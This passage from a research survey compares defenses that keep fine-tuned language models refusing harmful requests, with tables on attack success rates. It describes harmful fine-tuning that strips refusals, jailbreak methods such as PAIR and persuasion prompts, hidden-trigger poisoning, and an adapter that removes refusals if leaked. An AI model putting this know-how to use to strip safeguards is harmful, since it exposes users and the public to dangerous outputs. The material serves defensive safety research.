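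The comparison with mixing uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same news task, with 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful ones from AdvBench. The mixing arm adds 500 safe examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The table gives ASR on three sets of harmful requests (StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and HarmBench), with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

| Method | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
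|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.90% | 0.32% | 3.00% | 9.50% |
| Lisa | 79.40% | 0.96% | 3.50% | 13.50% |
| Mixing | 90.80% | 15.65% | 46.00% | 84.50% |
| SafeGrad | 87.20% | 1.32% | 2.00% | 9.00% |
| PACT | 87.80% | 2.56% | 1.50% | 1.00% |

Mixing barely helped on two of the three tests. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, and most of the paper's scores are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues ran all 200. If so, a fully compliant model would score about 50%, and the 46% score with mixing shows almost no protection.

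The number of safety examples cannot explain this failure. In *Unforgotten Safety*, half as many safety examples kept ASR near 6% against the same number of harmful ones, though they matched the model's original alignment data unusually well. PKU-SafeRLHF comes from the research group that made BeaverTails, whose "safe" answers are often not refusals. Wang and colleagues describe their 500 examples only as safe, so many of these may not have been refusals either. The gap between 15.65% on StrongREJECT and 84.50% on HarmBench also suggests that the examples taught the model to refuse only some kinds of request.

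Wang and colleagues tested several values for three of PACT's settings but only one version of mixing. Their result shows that PACT beats mixing in 500 unsuitable examples. SafeGrad is a more informative comparison because it also trains on safety data. It came within one point of PACT on accuracy and within eight points on HarmBench.

PACT also has drawbacks compared with mixing. It took 60% more training time and 82% more memory than plain fine-tuning, while adding 500 safety examples to 5,000 lengthens training by 10%. The PACT model was three points less accurate than the mixing model. It also gave fewer harmful answers on HarmBench than the original aligned model, so it needed a test for over-refusal, which Wang and colleagues did not run.

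Their other results are no more favorable to weight protection. With 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA held HarmBench ASR to 9.0% on Llama-3.1-8B after mathematics training but left it at 95.0% on Qwen2.5-7B after news classification.

### Buffer-and-Reinforce against 100 safety examples

Ham and colleagues deliberately make the model harmful while it learns the user's task. Training on an example raises the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An aligned model might give the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, which makes 1 − p equal to 0.99. If a jailbroken model gives the same word 0.95, 1 − p is only 0.05. The jailbroken model therefore learns little from harmful examples, but it can still learn a task such as mathematics.

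The method has four steps:

1. Before any customer arrives, the provider trains an adapter called BufferLoRA on 5,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. With BufferLoRA attached, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 88% of harmful requests.
2. With BufferLoRA attached and frozen, the provider trains a second adapter, ReinforceLoRA, to refuse again. Its training data are 2,500 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 harmless requests with helpful answers.
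3. The provider attaches BufferLoRA and trains a new adapter on the customer's data.
4. The provider removes BufferLoRA and merges the customer's adapter with ReinforceLoRA.

The merged weights are

W_final = W + ½ · (W_user + (I − 0.1 · QQᵀ) · W_reinforce)

where W is the original weight matrix and the columns of Q span the output directions that the customer's adapter uses. The projection removes a tenth of ReinforceLoRA's effect along those directions, so that the two adapters interfere less.

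In the main experiment, a user submits 1,000 examples, a mix of mathematics and harmful examples from BeaverTails. The mixing arm adds 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails test requests for each fraction of harmful examples in the user's data, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
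| Plain fine-tuning | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| Mixing | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 74.0% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| Lisa | 14.7% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| AsFT | 21.1% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

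On harmless data, mixing in 100 safety examples made the model as safe as Buffer-and-Reinforce did, and much safer than the two weight-protection methods, Safe LoRA and AsFT, did. Mixing was still safer than those two at a harmful fraction of 0.1, but less safe at 0.3, where the data contained three harmful examples for every safety example.

The results at a harmful fraction of 0.1 vary with the size of the dataset, the task and the model:

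- As the user's data grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, harmful answers under mixing fell from 29.0% to 19.0%, while under plain fine-tuning they rose from 61.8% to 80.0%. If Ham and colleagues kept safety data at 10%, the number of safety examples grew from 50 to 250 over this range. Buffer-and-Reinforce stayed between 8.2% and 9.1%.
- On sentiment, mixing gave 17.6% harmful answers and Buffer-and-Reinforce 10.2%, but mixing was 1.2 points more accurate. On news classification, the rates were 16.1% and 7.5%, and mixing was 1.4 points less accurate.
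- On Gemma-2-9B, mixing's 18.5% was worse than Safe LoRA's 7.8%, AsFT's 5.5% and the new method's 3.0%. On Qwen3-4B, mixing gave 27.3%, compared with 14.2% for Safe LoRA and 5.5% for Buffer-and-Reinforce. Safe LoRA's accuracy there was only 56.8%, while the other two scored 80.0%.

The mixing arm had two disadvantages. Buffer-and-Reinforce used 2,500 refusals, 25 times as many safety examples as the mixing arm. Ham and colleagues also tuned the settings of six baselines but not the number of safety examples for mixing. Tuning made a large difference to other methods. Lisa's rate of harmful answers, for example, ranged from 73.6% to 26.8% depending on the strength of its pull, and the paper reports the best setting.

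In an ablation at a harmful fraction of 0.1, the researchers fine-tuned the model as usual and merged in ReinforceLoRA, without the buffer or the projection. Harmful answers fell from 75.2% to 9.6%, close to the full method's 8.4%. An adapter trained on refusals, which is another way to use safety data, can therefore provide most of the safety gain. The buffer and the projection mainly raise accuracy, from 67.3% to 77.5%. On harmless data, the buffer adds little even to accuracy. Merging ReinforceLoRA with the projection but no buffer gave 8.5% harmful answers and 75.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% and 76.4% for the full method.

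A stronger mixing baseline would probably narrow the safety gap at a harmful fraction of 0.1. It might not close the gap at 0.5 or above, where a provider would need hundreds of refusals to match the harmful examples. Buffer-and-Reinforce's seven-point lead in mathematics accuracy is unlikely to come from a weak baseline, since more refusals would not teach the model arithmetic. But it has no comparable lead on the other tasks and models.

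Mixing took 4.21 minutes per customer, and Buffer-and-Reinforce took 4.18 after a one-time preparation of 30 minutes. The provider must also guard BufferLoRA, because anyone who obtains it can use it to remove the model's refusals. The main comparisons do not include over-refusal.

### The case that harmful user data defeat mixing

Yi and colleagues argue that mixing has a weakness that better tuning would not fix. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment labels, and raised the harmful fraction from 0.05 to 0.25. Every defense that needs safety data got the same 100 safety examples.

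| Method | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Mixing | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

These are shares of harmful answers. Task accuracy stayed close to 94% for all four methods.

Their explanation is that harmful examples and refusals pull the weights in opposite directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of the user's data and the gradient of the safety data. It was 0.02 when the user's data were harmless, so the two did not conflict. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were. Mixing adds the two gradients, so each step is a compromise between them. At a harmful fraction of 0.25, the model trained with mixing became steadily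 more harmful during training, whereas at a fraction of 0.05 it stayed safe.

SafeGrad uses the same projection as A-GEM to remove the part of the user's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient. Unlike A-GEM, it then adds the safety gradient to every step, with a weight of 1. Its safety loss uses KL divergence to train the model to match the aligned model's full set of output probabilities on the safety examples, whereas mixing trains the model on the refusals as text.

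The weight of 1 complicates the comparison. With 100 safety examples and 1,000 user examples, mixing gives the safety loss a weight of 0.1, and the model trains on each safety example ten times in ten passes. SafeGrad draws a safety batch at each of about 1,000 steps. If those batches also contain ten examples, the model trains on each safety example about 100 times.

The measured conflict is so small that this weight matters a great deal. A cosine of −0.05 means that the part of the user's gradient opposing safety is 5% as long as the whole gradient. If the user and safety gradients were equally long, a safety weight of 0.1 would outweigh that part two to one, and a weight of 1 would outweigh it 20 to one. The safety gradient shrinks once the model refuses reliably, so under mixing the opposing part can still be the larger of the two for a while. A heavier weight would restore the balance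 sooner, even without projection.

Yi and colleagues did not test a weight of 1 without the projection, but they did test SafeGrad with ordinary refusals instead of KL matching, in a run whose other figures match those for a harmful fraction of 0.20. This version gave 11.7% harmful answers, compared with 32.7% for mixing and 4.4% for full SafeGrad. KL matching therefore accounts for about 7 of the 28 points between mixing and SafeGrad, and the projection and heavier weight together account for the other 21. The weight probably matters more than the projection, since A-GEM, which has the projection but no safety term in its loss, was mostly less safe than mixing on harmful data.

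The advantage of KL matching is clearest when safety data are scarce. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad produced 4.6% harmful answers with KL matching and 31.5% with ordinary refusals.

The missing control would also take little compute. SafeGrad with ordinary refusals used about twice the GPU memory-time of plain fine-tuning, and the KL version used almost four times as much. A provider could mix in one refusal for every user example, which also gives a weight of 1, with about the same GPU memory-time as the ordinary-refusal version. That much refusal data would probably increase over-refusal, as it did in the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. SafeGrad might too, but Yi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

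Part of their argument still holds. A provider does not know how many harmful examples a customer has uploaded, so it cannot choose a matching number of refusals. An amount that works at 5% harmful data can fail at 25%, while SafeGrad's results hardly changed over that range. But mixing can work despite conflicting gradients. In *Unforgotten Safety*, it remained effective with two harmful examples for every safety example, a worse ratio than the one at which Yi and colleagues measured 16.7%. How well the refusals suit the model and the test seems to matter at least as much as their number.

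### Refusals phrased as instructions, tests phrased as questions

LSSF, the first of these methods to change the weights directly, builds its correction from a deliberately damaged copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and record how its weights change. Reversing that change gives a safety vector δ, and adding δ to a customer's fine-tuned model should restore refusals. But δ also contains changes that reduce general ability, so LSSF keeps only part of it:

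W_final = W_fine-tuned + α · P · δ

To build P, the researchers run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model and find the main directions of each layer's outputs. For example, if δ changes two outputs by (2, 1) and the refusals activate only the first, LSSF adds (2, 0) when α = 1.

Their mixing baseline is listed as VLGuard, after a similar defense for models that process images. It adds 500 examples from the Bianchi dataset to 50,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones, which gives the safety data a weight of about 0.01. The table shows how often the models responded safely to three sets of harmful requests after LoRA training on news classification, so higher is better.

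| Model | Method | Accuracy | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 86% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| | Mixing | 85% | 92% | 56% | 21% |
| | LSSF | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 91% | 9% | 50% | 19% |
| | Mixing | 92% | 78% | 54% | 13% |
| | LSSF | 92% | 100% | 98% | 93% |

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a mixture with 1% safety data raised Llama's safe responses on AdvBench from 4% to 92%, although they conclude that safety data have a limited effect when the training set contains harmful data. The mixture failed only on HarmfulQA and CATQA, and the same pattern holds on their other two tasks. The likely reason is phrasing, which also mattered in the tests by Bianchi and colleagues. The Bianchi examples are questions rewritten as instructions, and AdvBench also consists of instructions, while HarmfulQA and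 CATQA consist of questions.

The choice of data also favored LSSF. Zhou and colleagues took both the harmful examples in the user's data and the examples used to damage the model and compute P from PKU-SafeRLHF. LSSF was therefore built with the same kind of harmful data it was tested on, while mixing used refusals from a different source.

The researchers could have run a better mixing baseline, since they had also prepared up to 2,500 PKU-SafeRLHF requests with refusals written by the aligned model. They mixed these into the training data only to test whether LSSF still works when the data include safety examples. Lisa's 500 safe examples apparently came from this set too. On news classification, Llama with Lisa responded safely to between 92% and 96% of requests on all three tests, although its accuracy fell to 80%. Zhou and colleagues still recommend adding safety data to the training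 set before applying LSSF.

### A closer contest on harmless data

WSR-Tune provides the best evidence for weight protection in this group because Kim and colleagues compared it with mixing on six aligned models and used suitable safety data. Their default safety dataset, Circuit Breakers, pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the user's data were harmless mathematics problems. They averaged ASR over direct harmful requests and three methods for generating jailbreak prompts, and counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

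| Model | Plain: ASR | Mixing: ASR | WSR-Tune: ASR | Plain: accuracy | Mixing: accuracy | WSR-Tune: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 13.6% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 46.6% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
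| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

WSR-Tune was safer than mixing on every model and at least as accurate on most. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly tied. On Qwen and Gemma, mixing left the model somewhat less safe than plain fine-tuning did, though all three rates were low.

Nearly all of mixing's failures were on disguised requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it blocked every direct request and all but 0.4% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. But PAIR, which uses a language model to refine its attacks, succeeded with 18.9% of its prompts, and PAP, which relies on persuasion, succeeded with 35.0%. Mixing in refusals of persuasive requests might lower these rates but would risk the over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues saw. The main WSR-Tune results do not cover over-refusal.

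Kim and colleagues also combined the two methods and present the results as evidence that they complement each other. Adding WSR-Tune to mixing lowered ASR from 13.6% to 9.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.8% to 2.9% on the 13B model. But WSR-Tune alone reached 6.9% and 1.4%, so mixing in refusals with WSR-Tune made both models less safe. Refusals of plain harmful requests may teach the model too narrow an idea of what to refuse, so disguised requests can get through.

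In Kim and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of WSR-Tune's lead over mixing came from the simpler step of freezing the most safety-relevant weights, rather than from the new coordinates. Freezing those weights without the rotation gave an ASR of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%, both already better than mixing. Adding the rotation lowered ASR by another two points but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Freezing 1% of the rotated weights worked as well as freezing 10%.

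### Papers without a mixing arm

Asif and Amiri appear to compare RefusalGuard only with plain LoRA and other protection methods. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compare CSULoRA with plain LoRA and five defenses, none of which mixes refusals into the user's data.

CSULoRA refines Safe LoRA's idea. It starts from the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights and finds the main directions of that difference on both the input and the output side of each layer. These divide a LoRA update into four parts, according to whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither lie along the alignment directions. CSULoRA keeps the part that matches on both sides and multiplies each of the others by

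1 / (1 + E_part / E_ref)

Here E_part is the sum of the squared entries in that part, and E_ref is the same sum for the matching part plus 5% of the total across all four parts. If the matching part has a sum of 1 and the others have sums of 1, 1 and 7, E_ref is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. CSULoRA then multiplies the other three parts by 0.6, 0.6 and about 0.18.

In the researchers' test, 1,000 of 20,000 training examples were harmful. CSULoRA cut ASR on Llama-3.2-3B from 60.6% to 1.7%, while the instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%. On Gemma-3-4B, ASR fell from 48.9% to 1.4% and the score rose from 84.4% to 85.8%. CSULoRA had the lowest ASR of any method in the test on both models.

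CSULoRA's rule shrinks an update most where it lies mainly outside the alignment directions. If fine-tuning updates are nearly perpendicular to those directions, as the AsFT measurements suggest, CSULoRA may shrink most of the update whether or not that helps safety. Comparing it with scaling the whole update down by one constant factor would test this.

CSULoRA does not include a mixing baseline, which would have needed 1,000 refusals, one for each harmful example, and about 5% more training. The five defenses that CSULoRA beat ran at default or recommended settings. SaLoRA, for example, used 64 safety examples, although its developers used about 300.

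## Weight protection when the training data contain harmful examples

WSR-Tune outperformed mixing when the training data were harmless mathematics problems. Two experiments from 2026 test other kinds of weight protection on data that include harmful examples. Neither compares protection with mixing, so they can show whether protection works better than no defense and how much harmful data it withstands, but not whether mixing in refusals would have worked as well.

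### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Jungseob Lee and colleagues chose their layers using an aligned model that had lost its refusals after they fine-tuned it on harmful examples. They ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same request, replaced the fine-tuned model's internal vectors at one layer with the original's for every word generated, and checked whether refusal came back.

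They repeated this at different layers. Swapping the vectors at an early layer had no effect, but from a certain depth onward the model refused again. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this depth was about layer 17, counting from 0. The researchers then froze every layer of the aligned model up to that depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning.

On Llama this freezes 18 of 32 layers, which removes more than half of the trainable weights. Freezing that many might weaken any training, whichever layers were chosen, so the researchers ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. Both versions can train the same number of weights, so if freezing the chosen layers preserves more refusal, the difference has to come from their position.

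The control is imperfect because the two sets of layers overlap. They share four layers on Llama but 32 on Yi-1.5-9B, where the researchers froze 40 of 48 layers. The large overlap makes a difference between the two versions hard to detect on Yi-1.5-9B.

The next table shows the results after fine-tuning on 100 examples, all of them harmful. Each range covers three random seeds. Llama Guard judged whether answers were unsafe.

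| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal with chosen layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, chosen layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
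| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

All six models refused more than 90% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, even with the chosen layers frozen. Freezing a layer where refusal can be restored therefore does not necessarily protect refusal during fine-tuning.

The same happened with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues also froze the bands SPPFT's developers had published for four other models. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and the published band did not clearly beat an equally wide band higher in the model for any of the four. SPPFT's developers had tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with a hidden trigger, so 100 openly harmful examples are a harder test than those they reported.

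### Less refusal, but also less harm

On every model, freezing the chosen layers produced fewer unsafe answers than freezing nothing, an effect that appears in the last three columns of the table but not in the refusal rates. The control showed little of this improvement. On OLMo-2-13B, counting every answer without a stock refusal as a successful attack would give an ASR of at least 99%, while scoring with Llama Guard gives an ASR between 23% and 63%.

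Of 1,800 pooled answers from the models with frozen layers, 30% contained no stock refusal but were safe according to Llama Guard, compared with 7% when no layers were frozen. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, the frozen Llama repeated the request and ended the sentence with "is highly illegal and unethical." Such answers were much less common on Llama (9%) than on OLMo-2-13B (54%).

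Phrase matching can also make a model look safer than it is. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a code-writing version of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases the answer began with a refusal and then turned harmful. A scorer that looks only for refusal phrases near the start would probably count those answers as safe. This error was much rarer in the data from Lee and colleagues, where only 736 of 91,090 answers contained a refusal phrase but were unsafe according to Llama Guard. The reliability of phrase matching therefore depends on the model and its training data.

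### A few harmful examples by accident

Freezing worked much better against small numbers of harmful examples. The number needed to break an undefended model's safety varies by model, so the researchers used a different number for each. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Chosen layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
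| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The position of the frozen layers clearly matters on the first three models. On Qwen the advantage is small, and on Yi the control protects nearly as well, as expected when the two sets of frozen layers are mostly the same. On Llama, freezing still worked with ten harmful examples but failed with 25.

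The case closest to what a provider faces is a legitimate task with harmful examples mixed into the training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. They measured how well each model learned the task by its loss on held-out answers, where lower is better.

| Harmful share | Layers frozen | Refusal | Unsafe answers | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
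| Before fine-tuning | | 92–96% | 4–5% | 1.94 |
| 5% | None | 0–10% | 78–94% | 1.44–1.53 |
| | Chosen layers | 74–92% | 8–16% | 1.52–1.56 |
| | Control | 2–6% | 80–90% | 1.35–1.37 |
| 15% | None | 0–2% | 82–98% | 1.46–1.49 |
| | Chosen layers | 8–14% | 42–66% | 1.54 |
| | Control | 0–2% | 68–96% | 1.35–1.36 |
| 35% | None | 0–2% | 98–100% | 1.44–1.45 |
| | Chosen layers | 0–4% | 64–86% | 1.53–1.55 |
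| | Control | 0–2% | 88–98% | 1.34–1.36 |

With five harmful examples in the mixture, the frozen model kept most of its refusals and almost nine tenths of the improvement in task loss. It refused none of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 6% before fine-tuning. When 15% of the mixture was harmful, the model lost nearly all its refusals but learned the task just as well. The control learned the task best, so freezing the early layers reduces learning somewhat. The researchers measured task learning by loss on reference answers, a rougher measure than task accuracy, which they did not report for these runs.

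These results support freezing as a safeguard against accidents, such as a few harmful conversations in a customer's data that nobody noticed or that the provider's filter missed. The results don't support relying on freezing against a customer who decides how many harmful examples to upload.

### SaLoRA on harmless and contaminated data

SaLoRA blocks the adapter's output along 32 directions per layer that the aligned model uses to handle harmful requests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned both models for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, then counted stock refusals on 100 harmful requests.

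On Llama, the refusal rate rose from 82% before fine-tuning to 95% with plain LoRA and 99% with SaLoRA. On Qwen, it was 100% before fine-tuning and 99% with either method. These results are consistent with Li, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that SaLoRA suits harmless data, but plain LoRA made Llama refuse more, so there was no loss for SaLoRA to prevent, and its lead of four requests in 100 could easily be chance. The Alpaca tests by SaLoRA's developers are better evidence, because plain LoRA did make the models less safe in those tests.

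The survey then mixed 250 harmful examples from AdvBench into the training set, making 5% of the set harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also ran SaLoRA at 5%, training for three passes on 20,000 examples, of which 1,000 were harmful ones from BeaverTails. Both groups counted any answer without a stock refusal as harmful.

| Test | Model | LoRA: ASR | SaLoRA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 84% |
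| Li, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 94% | 88% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 48.9% | 54.6% |

SaLoRA improved safety in three of the four cases, but never enough to make the model safe, and it made Gemma slightly less safe. It had little effect on task performance in the second study, where instruction-following scores stayed within 1.4 points of plain LoRA's.

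Some of the answers counted in the 84% and 88% may be harmless, like the frozen OLMo model's warnings. Li, Liu and colleagues note that keyword matching cannot show whether a refusal was effective and recommend reporting a harm classifier's results alongside it, but they give only the keyword figures for SaLoRA.

In another of the survey's experiments, Lisa cut harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on film-review sentences with 10% harmful data. But the fine-tuned models labeled only 53% to 55% of the sentences correctly, hardly better than guessing between two labels, while other studies reached about 95% on the same task. Because the training setup did not teach the models their task, Lisa's weak protection in this experiment is little evidence of how it would perform in practice.

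### Why the results differ at 5%

Freezing layers preserved 74% to 92% of refusals when 5% of the training data were harmful, while SaLoRA preserved 12% to 16% in the survey. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which method is better.

The two tests differ most in the number of harmful examples, which was five in one and 250 in the other. Freezing had already failed on Llama-3.1-8B with 25 harmful examples, so it would probably have failed on the survey's mixture too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when hidden triggers were planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning may not follow the same rule exactly, but the results from Lee and colleagues fit it, since adding 85 harmless examples to 15 harmful ones did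 not preserve refusal.

Training length adds to the gap. Three passes through 100 examples in batches of four take 75 updates and show the model harmful examples 15 times in total, compared with 250 times in a single pass through the survey's mixture. The methods also restrict training to very different degrees. Freezing stops all change in more than half of Llama's layers, whereas SaLoRA lets every adapted layer change outside its 32 directions.

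The number of harmful examples does not fully explain how harmful a model becomes. On the same Llama-3.2-3B model, plain LoRA ended up much less harmful after 1,000 BeaverTails examples than after 250 from AdvBench, despite the longer training. The two groups used different harmful answers, training recipes and user tasks, any of which could be responsible. Testing both defenses on both mixtures would take only a few more runs and would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

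Providers should therefore be wary of a claim that a defense "works at 5%". Ten harmful examples, about the most that freezing withstood on Llama, are 10% of a set of 100 but 0.2% of a set of 5,000. Freezing may not withstand even 0.2% in the larger set, because a long run on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself, and Lee and colleagues did not test freezing on long runs.

Methods that only limit how the weights move do worse when a larger share of the training data is harmful. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), most of the regularization-based defenses tested on half-harmful user data left models far more harmful than the aligned starting model. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), Lisa averaged a harm score of 52.5 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 70.7 for no defense. Both papers propose rival methods, so their results may understate how well these defenses can perform.

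### What a mixing arm would have shown

Lee and colleagues could have added five or ten refusals to each set of 100 examples and trained all the layers. This might have preserved safety where freezing layers failed, since ten refusals were enough against 100 harmful examples in the original Safe LoRA experiments. But mixing also becomes less effective as harmful examples increase, and in tests by Ham and colleagues it had fallen behind AsFT when the harmful fraction reached 0.3. Testing mixing with 5%, 15% and 35% harmful data would have shown whether and where one approach overtakes the other.

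Freezing might have compared better on over-refusal. With 5% harmful data, the frozen model refused most harmful requests and no harmless ones, while heavily weighted mixing raised refusals on XSTest to about a quarter in the three-task experiments. Freezing also needs no refusal examples during the customer's run, only a one-time search for the right layers. If mixing matched freezing's safety but made the model more cautious, a provider expecting a few stray harmful examples would have good reason to prefer freezing. An experiment combining the two would show whether the refusal examples let freezing work at higher fractions of harmful data.

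The survey and SaLoRA's developers could both have mixed the pairs that locate the safety directions into the training data. About 300 pairs would lengthen training by only 6% and outnumber the 250 harmful examples. Mixing worked in *Unforgotten Safety* even with two harmful examples for every safety example, so an ASR above 80% for SaLoRA looks weak. However, the studies used different models and judges, so a fair comparison needs both methods tested in the same experiment.

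Kim and colleagues did compare mixing with two other protection methods on harmless data. SN-Tune, which freezes individual neurons chosen as critical for safety, was less safe than plain fine-tuning on all six models. Its ASR was between 22% and 54%, compared with 6% to 14% for mixing. The researchers chose learning rates separately for each method, which may explain part of SN-Tune's poor result. AsFT was safer than mixing on all six models but lost a lot of accuracy on five of them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it solved only 19.7% of the mathematics problems, about half as many as mixing did.

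## Comparing defenses at equal task accuracy and equal cost

AsFT's safety result in the tests by Kim and colleagues is hard to interpret because its task accuracy was low. Any method that stops a model from learning also tends to stop it from losing its refusals.

### Why learning less looks like safety

A provider could multiply a finished LoRA update by a number c between 0 and 1, so that a layer's weights become W₀ + c · BA. The customer gets the fine-tuned model at c = 1 and the original aligned model at c = 0. Values in between will usually give up some task accuracy and recover some refusals. This method is not based on any theory of safety, yet it could beat plain fine-tuning in any table that reports only attack success rate (ASR). Freezing, projecting and penalizing also restrict the update, so some of their benefit may come from weakening the fine-tuning.

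One way to check is to calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning a defense keeps:

share kept = (accuracy with the defense − accuracy before fine-tuning) / (accuracy with plain fine-tuning − accuracy before fine-tuning)

If a model solves 46% of problems before fine-tuning, 68% after plain fine-tuning and 57% with a defense, the defense keeps half the gain. The attack success rates of two defenses are comparable only if both keep a similar share of the gain.

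Fine-tuning can also make a model less harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B answered 27.0% of harmful requests harmfully before fine-tuning and only 8.5% after LoRA training on mathematics. A defense that kept this model close to its starting point would look less safe than fine-tuning with no defense, because it would preserve more of the original harmful behavior.

Unrealistically harsh training also distorts the comparison by making plain fine-tuning look worse than it is. In the *Safe LoRA* experiments, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised ASR by only about three points. A higher rate weakened refusal more but also made the model much less useful. Hsu and colleagues rightly left out the higher-rate case because ordinary users would not train that way.

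### Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four tasks whose answers a program can check: grade-school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice school science, and true-or-false questions about a passage. For each pair of model and task, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, giving 20 checkpoints per pair. They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 1,840 harmful requests from four collections.

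They report the most accurate checkpoint for both plain LoRA and Safe LoRA, and for Safe LoRA they also report the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy first and the share of harmful answers second.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
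| Science reasoning | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 67.7% / 3.3% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 76.4% / 5.1% | 85.6% / 6.5% | 82.8% / 1.8% | 85.6% / 5.2% |
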